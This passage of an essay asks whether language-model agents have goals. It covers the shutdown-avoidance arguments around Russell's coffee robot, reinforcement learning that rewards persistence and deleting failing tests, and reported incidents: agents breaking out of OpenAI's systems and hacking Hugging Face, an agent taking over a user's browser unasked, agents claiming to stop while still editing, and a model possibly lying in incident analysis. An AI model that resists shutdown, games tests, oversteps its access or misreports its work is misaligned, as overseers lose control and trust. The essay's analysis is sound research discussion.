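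In the simplest model, a goal-directed rat values pressing at

value of pressing = P(food | press) × V(food)

where P(food | press) is the chance that a press brings food and V(food) is what the food is now worth to the rat. When V(food) falls, the value of pressing falls with it, even though the rat has not touched the lever since. A habit has no such link to V(food). It is a stored tendency that changes only when the rat presses and something follows. So a rat that presses less is acting on the outcome, and a rat that carries on as before is acting from habit.

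*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the rats became averse to them because an injection of lithium chloride made them ill.

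In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. General sickness or fear could not easily explain this, because the control rats had also learned to dislike a food, and a later test confirmed that their aversion was about as strong. The rats received no food during the main test, so they could not learn to stop pressing by tasting the pellets again. They had to combine what they remembered about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Habit may still have contributed to the presses that remained.

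Later experiments showed that even a rat can be sensitive to an outcome in one part of a short sequence of actions and insensitive to it in another. Balleine and Dickinson had found that after a single illness, rats cut back on pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again and found they now disliked it. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found a reduction without this extra tasting. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the action's position in a sequence might explain the difference, so they trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Making the sucrose unattractive reduced the second action, the one just before the reward, but not the first. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. They concluded that different processes controlled the two steps.

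Researchers could run a similar test on a language agent, because the test depends only on behaviour. They might train a coding agent to produce a certain file for reward, make the file worthless, and see whether the agent kept producing it. Telling the agent that nobody wants the file would make the test too easy, since it may have learned to obey such messages. It would be better to let the agent learn this from the results of another task. If it then stopped producing the file, that would be evidence of goal-directed agency, though not of purposes of its own or of aims that persist between sessions.

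### Sutton on goals and experience

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it does not change the world. He also thinks text prediction provides no standard for the right thing to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that leads to reward.

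Patel asked how anyone could learn from a reward that comes once in ten years, such as the money from selling a start-up. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, one of the techniques he developed. The learner keeps an estimate V(*s*) of how much reward will follow from each situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it calculates

δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)

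where γ again makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the learner strengthens the action it has just taken. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, so the learner gets credit for the capture at once instead of waiting for the end of the game. This is one way a system could pursue a distant goal without anyone rewarding each step.

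Patel objected that developers already apply reinforcement learning to language models, and that a model that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to pure computation, whereas learning about the physical world requires acting in it. But he accepted that such systems can have a goal in mathematics, and that they are "in some way" given the goal of finding a proof. His complaint about the missing standard therefore applies to text prediction, and much less to an agent trained on whether its programs pass their tests.

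Sutton's complaint about learning is harder to answer. A squirrel that moves to a new garden learns where the nuts are, and the learning changes it. Sutton thinks the world is too big to teach a system everything in advance, so an agent should keep adjusting its weights as it works. An agent like Codex keeps its findings in its prompt instead. This may be enough for an afternoon's task, but it is a poor substitute for learning from months of experience in one place.

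They also disagreed about which part of intelligence matters most. Patel pointed out that no squirrel can make semiconductors, and that people learn skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic largely by copying their elders. Sutton considered such copying a small addition to trial and error. He may be right that it is a small part of intelligence, but the abilities in Carlsmith's argument, such as hacking and scientific research, all belong to the part that squirrels lack, so it could still account for most of the danger.

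Sutton's view also conflicts with Zador's. Sutton wants machines to learn from experience, while Zador argued in a 2019 paper that most animal behaviour is not learned. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador asks us to imagine one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If their adult abilities are equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. On this view, evolution does most of the training, and each animal learns only details such as where the fruit trees are. This makes Patel's suggestion that text could give a machine a useful starting point for learning from experience seem more reasonable, because animals don't start from nothing either.

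### Zador's lesson from machine vision

In his essay, Zador supports his warning about agency with the history of machine vision. In the 1960s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex works in stages. "Simple" cells respond to edges at particular angles, and "complex" cells combine information over a wider area. Many researchers hoped to explain sight by following the stages up to cells that recognise individual people. Engineers similarly worked on detecting edges, judging shape from shading and estimating motion as separate problems, and planned to combine the parts afterwards. In the Middlebrooks interview, Zador recalls that the field split vision into 12, 24 or 50 smaller problems and produced more papers on the best way to detect edges than he could count.

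The assembled vision systems struggled when the lighting changed or when one object partly hid another. Zador expected agents assembled from separate modules to struggle too. He also doubted that language models would be enough, and wrote that nobody could yet trust an agent based on one to submit a grant proposal through a government website.

The analogy also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Machine vision eventually worked once researchers stopped designing each stage by hand and trained whole networks on large collections of images. Zador's 2019 paper attributes much of this success to faster computers and more data. Neuroscience helped, since the work of Hubel and Wiesel inspired the design of those networks, but researchers didn't have to understand sight first. Agency might be solved the same way. The warning applies better to agents whose designers write separate routines for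 memory, reflection and planning than to agents that learn whole sequences of actions from reward, which is closer to how vision was solved. Zador would probably reply that recognising an object is one task, whereas an animal has to balance many, and that success with the first tells us little about the second.

In the essay, Zador argues that agency is an unsolved problem and that neuroscience could help both to build it and to make it safe. He does not argue that AI without agency is harmless. In the Middlebrooks interview, he uses "alignment" to mean the way animals coordinate their many objectives.

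## Two views of the danger if language models do lack agency

Zador has supported both of the main conclusions that people draw from AI's lack of agency. In 2019 he and Yann LeCun argued that AI would not try to take over, because it never evolved the instincts that make animals compete for dominance. In 2026, in response to the server attack, he called for giving AI a small set of wants, as animals have.

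### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal. They argue that intelligence does not supply the goal itself. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI did not go through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

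Zador and LeCun think people connect intelligence with dominance because humans descend from primates that used intelligence to win status. Orangutans and Asian elephants are also intelligent, but female orangutans do not seek dominance, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species sometimes fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expect AI to cause harm through weapons, lost jobs and failures in critical systems. They even imagine a world war between robot armies, though not one that the robots would start.

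The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between developers already subjects AI to natural selection. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* replies that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals, since people decide which systems "reproduce" and favour friendly, obedient ones. Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* similarly argues that developers select models for how well they perform tasks, so models apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, and nothing in this process rewards surviving on their own.

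This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct by default, but language models also learn from text by people who have one. Boudry answers that a model which deceives someone produces only the appearance of deception, just as one that professes undying love produces only the appearance of romance. He thinks real deception would need a "locus of interest", a lasting agent whose survival is at stake. He admits that the appearance could be worrying enough. A person can lose their savings to a deceptive agent even if it has no interests.

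### Why staying alive might matter

Heylighen thinks AI is mostly safe because it does nothing to maintain itself. The philosopher Kathryn Nave explains more fully what self-maintenance involves. MIT Learn's *Kathryn Nave, A Drive to Survive* (2026) describes an older tradition that used feedback to explain both guided missiles and animals, since both correct their course when pushed off it. Nave objects that organisms are unstable and have to keep producing themselves through metabolism. A missile can sit in a warehouse for years and remain a missile, but a mouse soon dies if it stops metabolising.

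*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which builds on Heylighen's work, argues that feelings require autopoiesis, a process in which a system continually produces and repairs itself, including its physical body, which events can help or harm. A robot's body would not be enough if the robot did nothing to produce it. A language model is active only while it processes an input, so between inputs there is nothing for an event to disturb. If it outputs "that makes me feel anxious", nothing in its internal functioning has changed.

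That may be right about feelings, but the arguments for catastrophe are about actions. The point about inactivity also applies only to the model, which does nothing between queries. The whole language agent can still continue a task, because a harness can query the model thousands of times a day and keep its plans in files. A system that depends on others may still be able to sustain itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that people often misunderstand self-replication as building oneself from scratch. An AI that copied itself onto rented computers would depend on the people who made the computers, but that dependence would do little to help anyone trying to shut it down.

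Amanda Gefter's essay for Quanta Magazine also draws on the idea that minds grow out of living bodies. She begins with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and turns to the experiment's transcripts. In a passage Polvinen (2026) quoted when recommending the essay, she concludes that today's systems "show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires" and compares such stories to marketing copy.

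Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also blames the industry. He thinks the public has accepted its warnings too readily because technology companies have been allowed to set the terms of debate. He thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities. Commercial motives are a good reason to check companies' claims about their products, but Omohundro and Bostrom published their arguments before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and whether the arguments are sound doesn't depend on who benefits from them. The argument over probabilities continues. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, takes issue with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

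Two researchers who study living systems give more technical reasons for the same doubts. Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, observes that developers have overwhelmingly built AI as tools with no motivations of their own, and considers what this means for fears of a robot takeover. Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms live in a "large world" where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms exist in a "small world" where all problems are well-defined. He considers true agency in AI extremely unlikely and wants policy to focus on the dangers of narrow AI. However, asking a coding agent to make a website "feel faster" gives it a fairly ill-defined problem, and if the agent finds a workable solution, the distinction between the two worlds matters less for safety.

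### Shea on where purposes come from

Shea makes a more limited claim. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he says people currently impose those purposes from outside, whereas an organism's purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour".

This might work as it does for the mouse, which forages because it needs food, and the food keeps it alive to forage again. A coding agent's work doesn't normally keep the agent running in this way. Whether it repairs a program well or badly, a user decides whether to start another session. This could change if agents had to earn the money for their own computing time, because their success would then help determine whether they kept running. Shea thinks developers can choose to build ever more powerful tools without giving AI purposes of its own.

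His distinction also explains how an AI can pursue an unwanted goal without having a purpose of its own. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it learns to delete the tests it fails. Nobody wanted this, but the purpose is still not the agent's own, because it came from the developers' reward.

For the same reason, the distinction doesn't make AI safe. A guided missile has no purposes of its own, but it is dangerous because it pursues an imposed purpose so well. AI could also become more coherent without acquiring its own purposes. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers who want to build AI agents will need to give them ways of achieving consistency and "unity of purpose". If the engineers succeed, an agent might pursue the same imposed aim across many situations, which would make it more like the systems that Carlsmith and Omohundro worry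 about.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example similar to Omohundro's chess robot, in which a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is "dead". He debated the example in 2019 with LeCun, Zador and Yoshua Bengio under a Facebook post about the *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

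Russell described a simple decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, with some probability *p*, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Its chance of success is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. So pressing is the best choice however small *p* is, as long as it carries no penalty.

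Zador questioned that last condition, arguing that real people would retaliate, or might build other robots to protect themselves. Let *q* be the probability that retaliation stops the robot. A robot that attacks has a 1 − *q* chance of not being stopped, so attacking is worthwhile only if *q* is smaller than *p*. The following figures assume that *p* is 1% and *q* is 30%.

| What the robot does | Chance of delivering the coffee |
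|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the off switch alone | 99% |
| Attacks the human, with no risk of retaliation | 100% |
| Attacks the human, with a 30% risk that retaliation stops it | 70% |
| Makes the off switch impossible to reach, without hurting anyone | 100% |

Zador is right that violence would often be a bad plan. But he also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch, which is the plan in the last row. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Under Zador's objection, the robot would choose a different method but still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

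LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, which is true of short tasks but not of open-ended goals. He also said that designers would be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, such as a penalty for harming people or a way to correct the robot's objective later. A large enough penalty would give the robot a reason not to attack the human. But Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could list all the necessary exceptions, and a penalty for violence would not stop a robot from hiding the off switch. Correcting the objective later works only if the robot allows it, and the robot could have a reason to resist, since changing its goal could prevent it from delivering the coffee just as switching it off would.

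Russell cited Facebook, which had chosen what to show people by maximising clicks, as a real case of a powerful system with the wrong objective. LeCun thought the case supported his own view, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. It probably supports both views, since people do give powerful systems bad objectives and can correct those objectives if the system doesn't interfere. Russell had already complained in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that people who propose just switching machines off talk as if a superintelligent machine could not think of that.

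Like Bostrom's argument, this doesn't require the robot to have purposes of its own, since survival isn't part of the reward. The robot does have to choose actions for their expected effects, know that someone could switch it off, and have some way of preventing that. Salib (2026) likewise says in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that readers can treat talk of an AI's goals and fears as metaphor without weakening his argument, as long as the AI can take complex steps towards its objective.

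In the comments on the HAL 9000 article, a contributor to the Human Progress newsletter offers the counterexample of an intelligent drone instructed to find a target and blow itself up. The drone has no instinct for self-preservation, but if it plans well, it will dodge when someone shoots at it on the way, because it cannot destroy the target after being shot down.

Late in the debate, LeCun made his best objection, which was that the AI systems of 2019 learned in advance and then carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". Such a system might not represent the coffee as a goal, and so might have no reason to protect its chance of getting it. *Fetch the Coffee* similarly concedes that a coffee machine on wheels with all its instructions hard-coded is not a serious worry. The argument is about a general planner that has to use a broad understanding of the world to work out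 how to get coffee. So the important question about a language agent is whether it plans in this way, and showing that it lacks drives doesn't answer that question.

### The missing part, and why developers may add it

Many researchers who agree that AI lacks an animal's motives expect developers to supply something similar. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) gives the example of a robot waiter, which to be useful must act without constant guidance, invent its own sub-goals, change its plans when something goes wrong, and keep learning. Minai argues that the same abilities would allow it to deceive and disobey, and that years of learning could erase the "factory settings" for good behaviour. He thinks the best we can expect is behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as with well-behaved people and trained animals.

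Minai also thinks any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation. But he defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, which builds much of that conclusion into the definition. A restaurant could use a robot waiter that avoids walls but doesn't resist being switched off. His point about sub-goals and continued learning is stronger, because customers would pay for both.

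The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed account of what is missing. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He estimates the learning subsystem makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume, and thinks it starts with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem contains innate circuits that respond to simple signals such as pain, sweetness or a dark shape overhead. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem, which learns to predict them and to plan accordingly.

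Genes can specify a circuit that responds to sweetness, but they cannot directly specify one that responds to the pantry, because each mouse learns about pantries for itself. Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. If a mouse repeatedly smells a cat just before a dark shape makes it flee, the predictor learns the connection. Eventually the smell, or even a plan to go where the smell was, is enough to trigger fear. A few innate reactions can therefore guide behaviour in situations that never arose during the species' evolution.

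In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, similarly proposed that the brain learns by optimising many cost functions, or quantities that learning should reduce. These differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows. For example, a crude innate preference for face-like patterns could make a baby look at faces, which would give the cortex the examples it needs to learn to recognise people. On this view, much of evolution's contribution was to shape what the brain learns from, and not just how it learns.

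If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, the absence of a steering subsystem in language models is no reason for comfort, because a developer could build a powerful learner and connect it to a simple reward long before anyone understood the rewards that lead people to treat each other decently.

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton, who doubts that language models have goals, proposed a step in this direction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematical system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. A health agent might track someone's sleep and exercise for months and be rewarded according to measurements such as resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second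 network could choose and combine these measurements, and adjust the reward according to whether the user was satisfied. They recognise that people would have fewer chances to intervene, but think that an agent that notices human concern could also be easier to correct.

Other researchers are trying to give language models something closer to hunger. *Metabolic Self-Organization* describes a small language model with a limited energy budget that it uses up as it generates tokens. Its hypothesis is that making the model's existence precarious could help produce agency. Heylighen finds it reassuring that AI has no stake in its own survival, but if this approach worked, it would give AI some of that stake.

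### Whether brain-like motives would be safer

If AI is going to have motives, one option is to copy human motives, which people already know how to live with. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues describe several proposals, such as imitating the brain's architecture and training AI on recordings of brain activity. Another is to work out the brain's cost functions and install them in AI, perhaps with changes. This is attractive because human motives already support friendship, guilt and concern for strangers, and they keep working in situations no designer planned for.

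Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that this would be "precisely half the story". He says that a reward function only constrains behaviour, and that something else has to produce the activity it constrains. Living things draw on the random fluctuations of their own bodies for this activity, and their motivation consists of keeping their possibilities as varied as the constraints allow. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its program runs exactly as written. Kiefer concludes that software cannot have real desires or values, even with a perfect copy of the brain's rewards, and that developers can instil values only in a system capable of valuing something.

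One of the models of motivation he discusses, called empowerment, shows why a lifelike motive need not be a safe one. An agent with this motive tries to maximise

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) measures how varied its future situations are, and H(S | A) measures how unpredictable they remain once we know its actions. Suppose an agent can reach any of four rooms, each by a different action, and uses all four actions equally often. Then H(S) is 2 bits, H(S | A) is 0, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks it in one room, its empowerment falls to 0. It is also 0 if the agent visits all four rooms but its actions have no influence on which one comes next.

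An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore have a direct reason to avoid confinement and shutdown. This follows from the motive itself, whereas Turner's theorem reaches a similar conclusion by averaging over many possible rewards. Kiefer doesn't think agency is essentially about preserving oneself whatever the consequences, and he hopes that openness to change could support moral behaviour. But whether it did would depend on which constraints went with the motive.

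Kiefer finds some reassurance in the idea that true agency requires "mortal" computation, in which the software dies with its hardware. Developers could not easily copy what such a system had learned, so it would be harder to scale up. He also doubts that ordinary AI will spontaneously become a successful schemer. Yet he describes how a cleaning robot could get its reward by not looking at messy rooms, and how a text predictor might in theory seize resources to make its inputs easier to predict. Such a text predictor could do a great deal of damage whether or not it had real desires.

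Byrnes accepts the hope behind brain-like motives but warns that nobody knows which reward functions would realise it. Neuroscientists have learned a lot about hunger and thirst, but they can't yet specify the innate circuits behind compassion or the wish to be liked. In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, he argued that their proposal leaves this problem unsolved. If a health agent is rewarded for the user's satisfaction and is sufficiently capable, it could increase its reward by deceiving or pressuring the user, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing the reward.

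Even an AI that copied human motives exactly would have human faults. Some people lie, and some seize power when they get the chance. Societies can limit the damage partly because each person has one body, needs sleep and eventually dies. The AI could run as thousands of copies, so it would need to be much more trustworthy than the people it resembled.

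## The case that skill at long tasks brings goal pursuit with it

Minai and Byrnes treat motives as something developers would have to supply, such as a drive for self-preservation or a set of innate rewards. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, thinks developers will get goal pursuit without trying to build it. In his view, an AI that can finish long and difficult tasks must already pursue goals in the sense that matters for safety, whatever its developers first trained it to do. If he is right, step 3 of the five-step argument stops being true once language agents become good at long tasks, even though they learned language first.

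### What Soares means by "wanting"

Soares made this argument in 2023, when some people were pointing out that language models didn't seem to want anything and asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Those models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Soares thinks this weakness and the apparent lack of wants are more or less the same fact.

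He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A chess engine wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there however its opponent moves. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples. But if a blender filled with oranges spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even if we knew nothing about its mechanism or whether it felt anything.

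Long tasks require this kind of wanting because unexpected things happen along the way. Suppose a biologist plans 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the right next step always depends on the results so far. A complete plan written in advance would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. The biologist instead has to work out each step after seeing the last result, and to succeed must keep pursuing the same goal after setbacks. This argument is based on what difficult tasks require, so it doesn't need the coherence theorems.

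Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target need not be the one developers trained the system on or asked it to pursue. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and these wants led them to leave many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that descendants were not what they wanted, though an alien observer might have concluded earlier that they were. An AI might likewise pursue a mix of things that usually accompanied success in training. If people then tried to shut it down, they would be an obstacle to those pursuits, and the system would be very good at getting past obstacles.

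Bensinger and colleagues, including Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, make the same two claims separately in *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from MIRI. They think superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour, and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares brought their case to a wide audience in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back on a period in which coding agents had begun to automate software tasks lasting hours, and had then broken out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies. That sequence fits Soares's prediction but is weak evidence for it, since agents with more skill and access could do more damage even if their goals were no stronger than before.

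### Five ways a language model could become goal-directed

Soares describes what a system must do to succeed, but not how a text predictor might come to do it. Someone asked this on an online forum before language agents were common. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggested five ways it could happen.

| Route | How it might lead to a repaired program | Use by late 2026 |
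|---|---|---|
| Imitating an agent | The model continues a record of a programmer at work | Standard |
| Filling in the action behind a stated result | The model completes "At 8 pm the tests passed, because at 7 pm…" | Not the usual way to train agents |
| Pursuing goals internally in order to predict text better | The network plans a repair so as to guess what a programmer would write | Unknown |
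| Reinforcement learning | Developers reward attempts that end with the tests passing | Standard |
| An outer loop that compares consequences | Software asks the model what each of ten repairs would do, then applies the best | Partly standard: agents run in loops, but the model usually picks its next action directly |

Christiano thought imitation posed little risk as long as the model imitated someone with good aims. Imitation is also unlikely to produce actions much cleverer than those of the people imitated. He was more worried about reinforcement learning, the outer loop and working backwards from results, which could create the classic dangers even if developers used most of their computing power on predicting text. So we can't judge how goal-directed a fully trained language model is from the fact that most of its training was on text.

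The third route is the most speculative. A network that predicts text has limited capacity, so it can compute and store only some of what would be useful. It could select what to compute and store by fixed rules, or by predicting which selection would lead to a better answer. If the second method works better, training will favour it, and the network will contain a little unintended goal pursuit. Christiano found one version especially worrying, in which a model has some other goal and predicts text well only because doing so serves that goal. Such a model might do well on safety tests for the same reason.

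One sceptic objected that long-term planning is a very inefficient way to produce the next token. This is a good objection for a model that only predicts text, but it is weaker for an agent whose reward depends on the outcome of hundreds of actions, because a little planning could save the agent a lot of wasted work.

The person who asked the question had struggled to see how a system that outputs text could act at all. In 2026 they added that the answer now seemed "blindingly obvious".

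### How rewarding finished tasks builds persistence

Reinforcement learning is the closest of Christiano's routes to the process Soares has in mind. Suppose a coding agent gets a program that calculates delivery dates, along with a test that fails whenever a delivery crosses the end of a month. If its first fix doesn't work, the agent can end the session with a summary of what it tried, or read the error message and try something else.

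The training software runs this task many times. A run earns a reward *R* of 1 if the test passes at the end and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple version of the method, the software then raises or lowers the probability of every action in the run in proportion to

A = *R* − *b*

where *b* is the average reward over all the runs. Actions from runs that did better than average become more likely, and actions from the others become less likely.

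Now suppose each repair has a 20% chance of working. Half the runs stop after one repair and pass the test 20% of the time. The other half allow up to five repairs and pass 1 − 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 67%. The average reward is about 0.44, so the persistent runs have an average *A* of about +0.24 and the others about −0.24. Over many runs, the agent becomes less likely to stop early, although the developers never offered a reward for persistence.

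Longer tasks strengthen this effect because they can contain several such obstacles in a row, and the agent has to get past all of them.

| Obstacles in the task | Success with one try at each | Success with up to five tries at each | Advantage of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | About 3 times |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30% | About 38 times |
| 5 | 0.03% | 14% | About 430 times |

The same reasoning applies to making a new plan, checking one's own work and finding a way around a missing tool. These habits help with nearly every task, whereas a fact about calendars helps with only a few, so training on thousands of different tasks reinforces the habits constantly. This probably produces a general skill at overcoming obstacles, which the agent can apply to whatever task it receives. Training can also reward an unwanted way of overcoming an obstacle, such as deleting a failing test.

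*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes an example of this kind of persistence. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a picture of an unwanted scrollbar, told it to look for the cause in the software his project depended on, and walked away. When he came back, it was opening browser windows on his computer. He had not told it to control a browser and didn't think it could.

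The agent had written its own test pages to reproduce the fault. To see them, it wrote code that found the right window and took a screenshot. The scrollbar was in a dialog box that opened only with a click or a keyboard shortcut, so the agent edited the application to simulate the shortcut after the page loaded. It then needed measurements from inside the page, so it wrote a small web server, made the page send the numbers there, and read them from a file.

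This counts as wanting in Soares's sense, at least for the length of the session. It also looks like the flexible pursuit of a goal that the thermostat lacks, although we can't tell from Willison's account which part of training produced it. Near the end, a safeguard switched the session from Fable to a weaker model, Opus. Opus had the full transcript, kept using the same tricks, and soon found and tested a fix. The agent kept pursuing the same goal after the model changed, which suggests that much of what kept it on course was in the transcript.

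### The part that talks and the part that acts

If training on tasks can produce goal pursuit, we may not be able to learn an agent's goals by talking to it. Yudkowsky (2026) argues this in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*. After using Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, he concluded that the part of the AI that talks to users did not seem to control the part that writes code or prose, even though the talking part seemed to want to obey users and apologised when it hadn't. He thinks the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the same pattern.

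Yudkowsky compares the part of an AI that talks to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and passed on Berlin's reassurances, which he probably believed. He learned of the German invasion only hours before it began, and he delivered Germany's excuses to the Soviet foreign minister. He had no control over the decision and wasn't hiding Germany's plans, so even a perfect test of his honesty would not have revealed them.

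People who think AI built on language models lacks agency often warn against inferring a mind from fluent talk. Yudkowsky agrees that talk is poor evidence of what steers an AI's behaviour, and argues that modest and agreeable talk therefore doesn't show that an AI lacks goals. A chatbot may tell users that it has no desires and is happy to accept correction because developers trained it to converse that way. Training that rewarded finished work may have more influence on how it acts in a long task.

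Some experiments fit this view. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026), an AI-written article about two preprints, describes one in which researchers repeatedly asked agents to tidy code that was already tidy. The agents often replied that they would stop making changes. On one set of tasks, up to 71.7% of the turns in which Claude Opus 4.8 said this also contained edits to the code.

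In the other study, the coding agent Claude Code worked on projects with an outdated instruction file. It pointed out the problem in 79 of 80 runs, but mostly followed the file anyway. Adding one instruction about which source should take priority raised the rate at which it followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This limits how far we can take the ambassador analogy, because the agent's actions depended much more on a clear outside instruction than on its own comments about the conflict.

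An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is also weak evidence. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine learning projects. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology is no evidence of whether such a charge is true. He adds that Anthropic had given Fable 5 hidden safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research, for example by changing the prompt or the network's internal activity. The company dropped the secrecy after criticism. A model affected in this way might have no information about why its work was poor, so any explanation it gave would be a guess.

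Investigators who use AI have the same difficulty. Platformer reports that the evaluator METR relied on AI agents to analyse transcripts of the Hugging Face incident and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a fictional AI, Sable, whose talk and actions are separated more sharply. Sable talks in English but mostly doesn't reason in any human language, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a retelling of the story. Someone who read everything Sable wrote in English would still miss most of its planning.

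### Whether this is the kind of wanting that matters

Critics of Soares mostly accept that agents can steer towards an outcome, but doubt that this is enough to make the agents dangerous. Chess engines and AlphaGo can beat almost anyone, but they model only the game, so they won't stop a person from tipping over the board. If steering towards a win counts as wanting it, a system that wants something may still be harmless.

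A dangerous system differs from the chess engine in the range of things it can use as means. Willison's agent went beyond the project's code to use his browsers, his list of open windows and a server it had written itself. An ordinary computer also gives an agent access to private files, passwords and other machines. An agent with that access could do much more harm than a chess engine, even if it were no more determined.

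Christiano objects that if an AI wants X only in the sense that it finds good ways to achieve X when the prompt asks for X, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, so he thinks it is a sleight of hand to define wanting as success at long tasks and then conclude that the AI will undermine its safety measures. The switch from Fable to Opus gives his objection some support, since a written record was enough to give a different model the same aim.

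This objection shows that Soares's first claim cannot establish the danger without the second. A system skilled at long tasks must keep returning to a target, but it escapes control only if that target differs from the one people gave it, or if it resists when they try to change the target. Soares's comparison with evolution shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. Control through prompts is also less reassuring during a long task, because an agent that has accepted a user's goal may, like the robot sent to fetch coffee, already have a reason to get around anyone who interrupts it.

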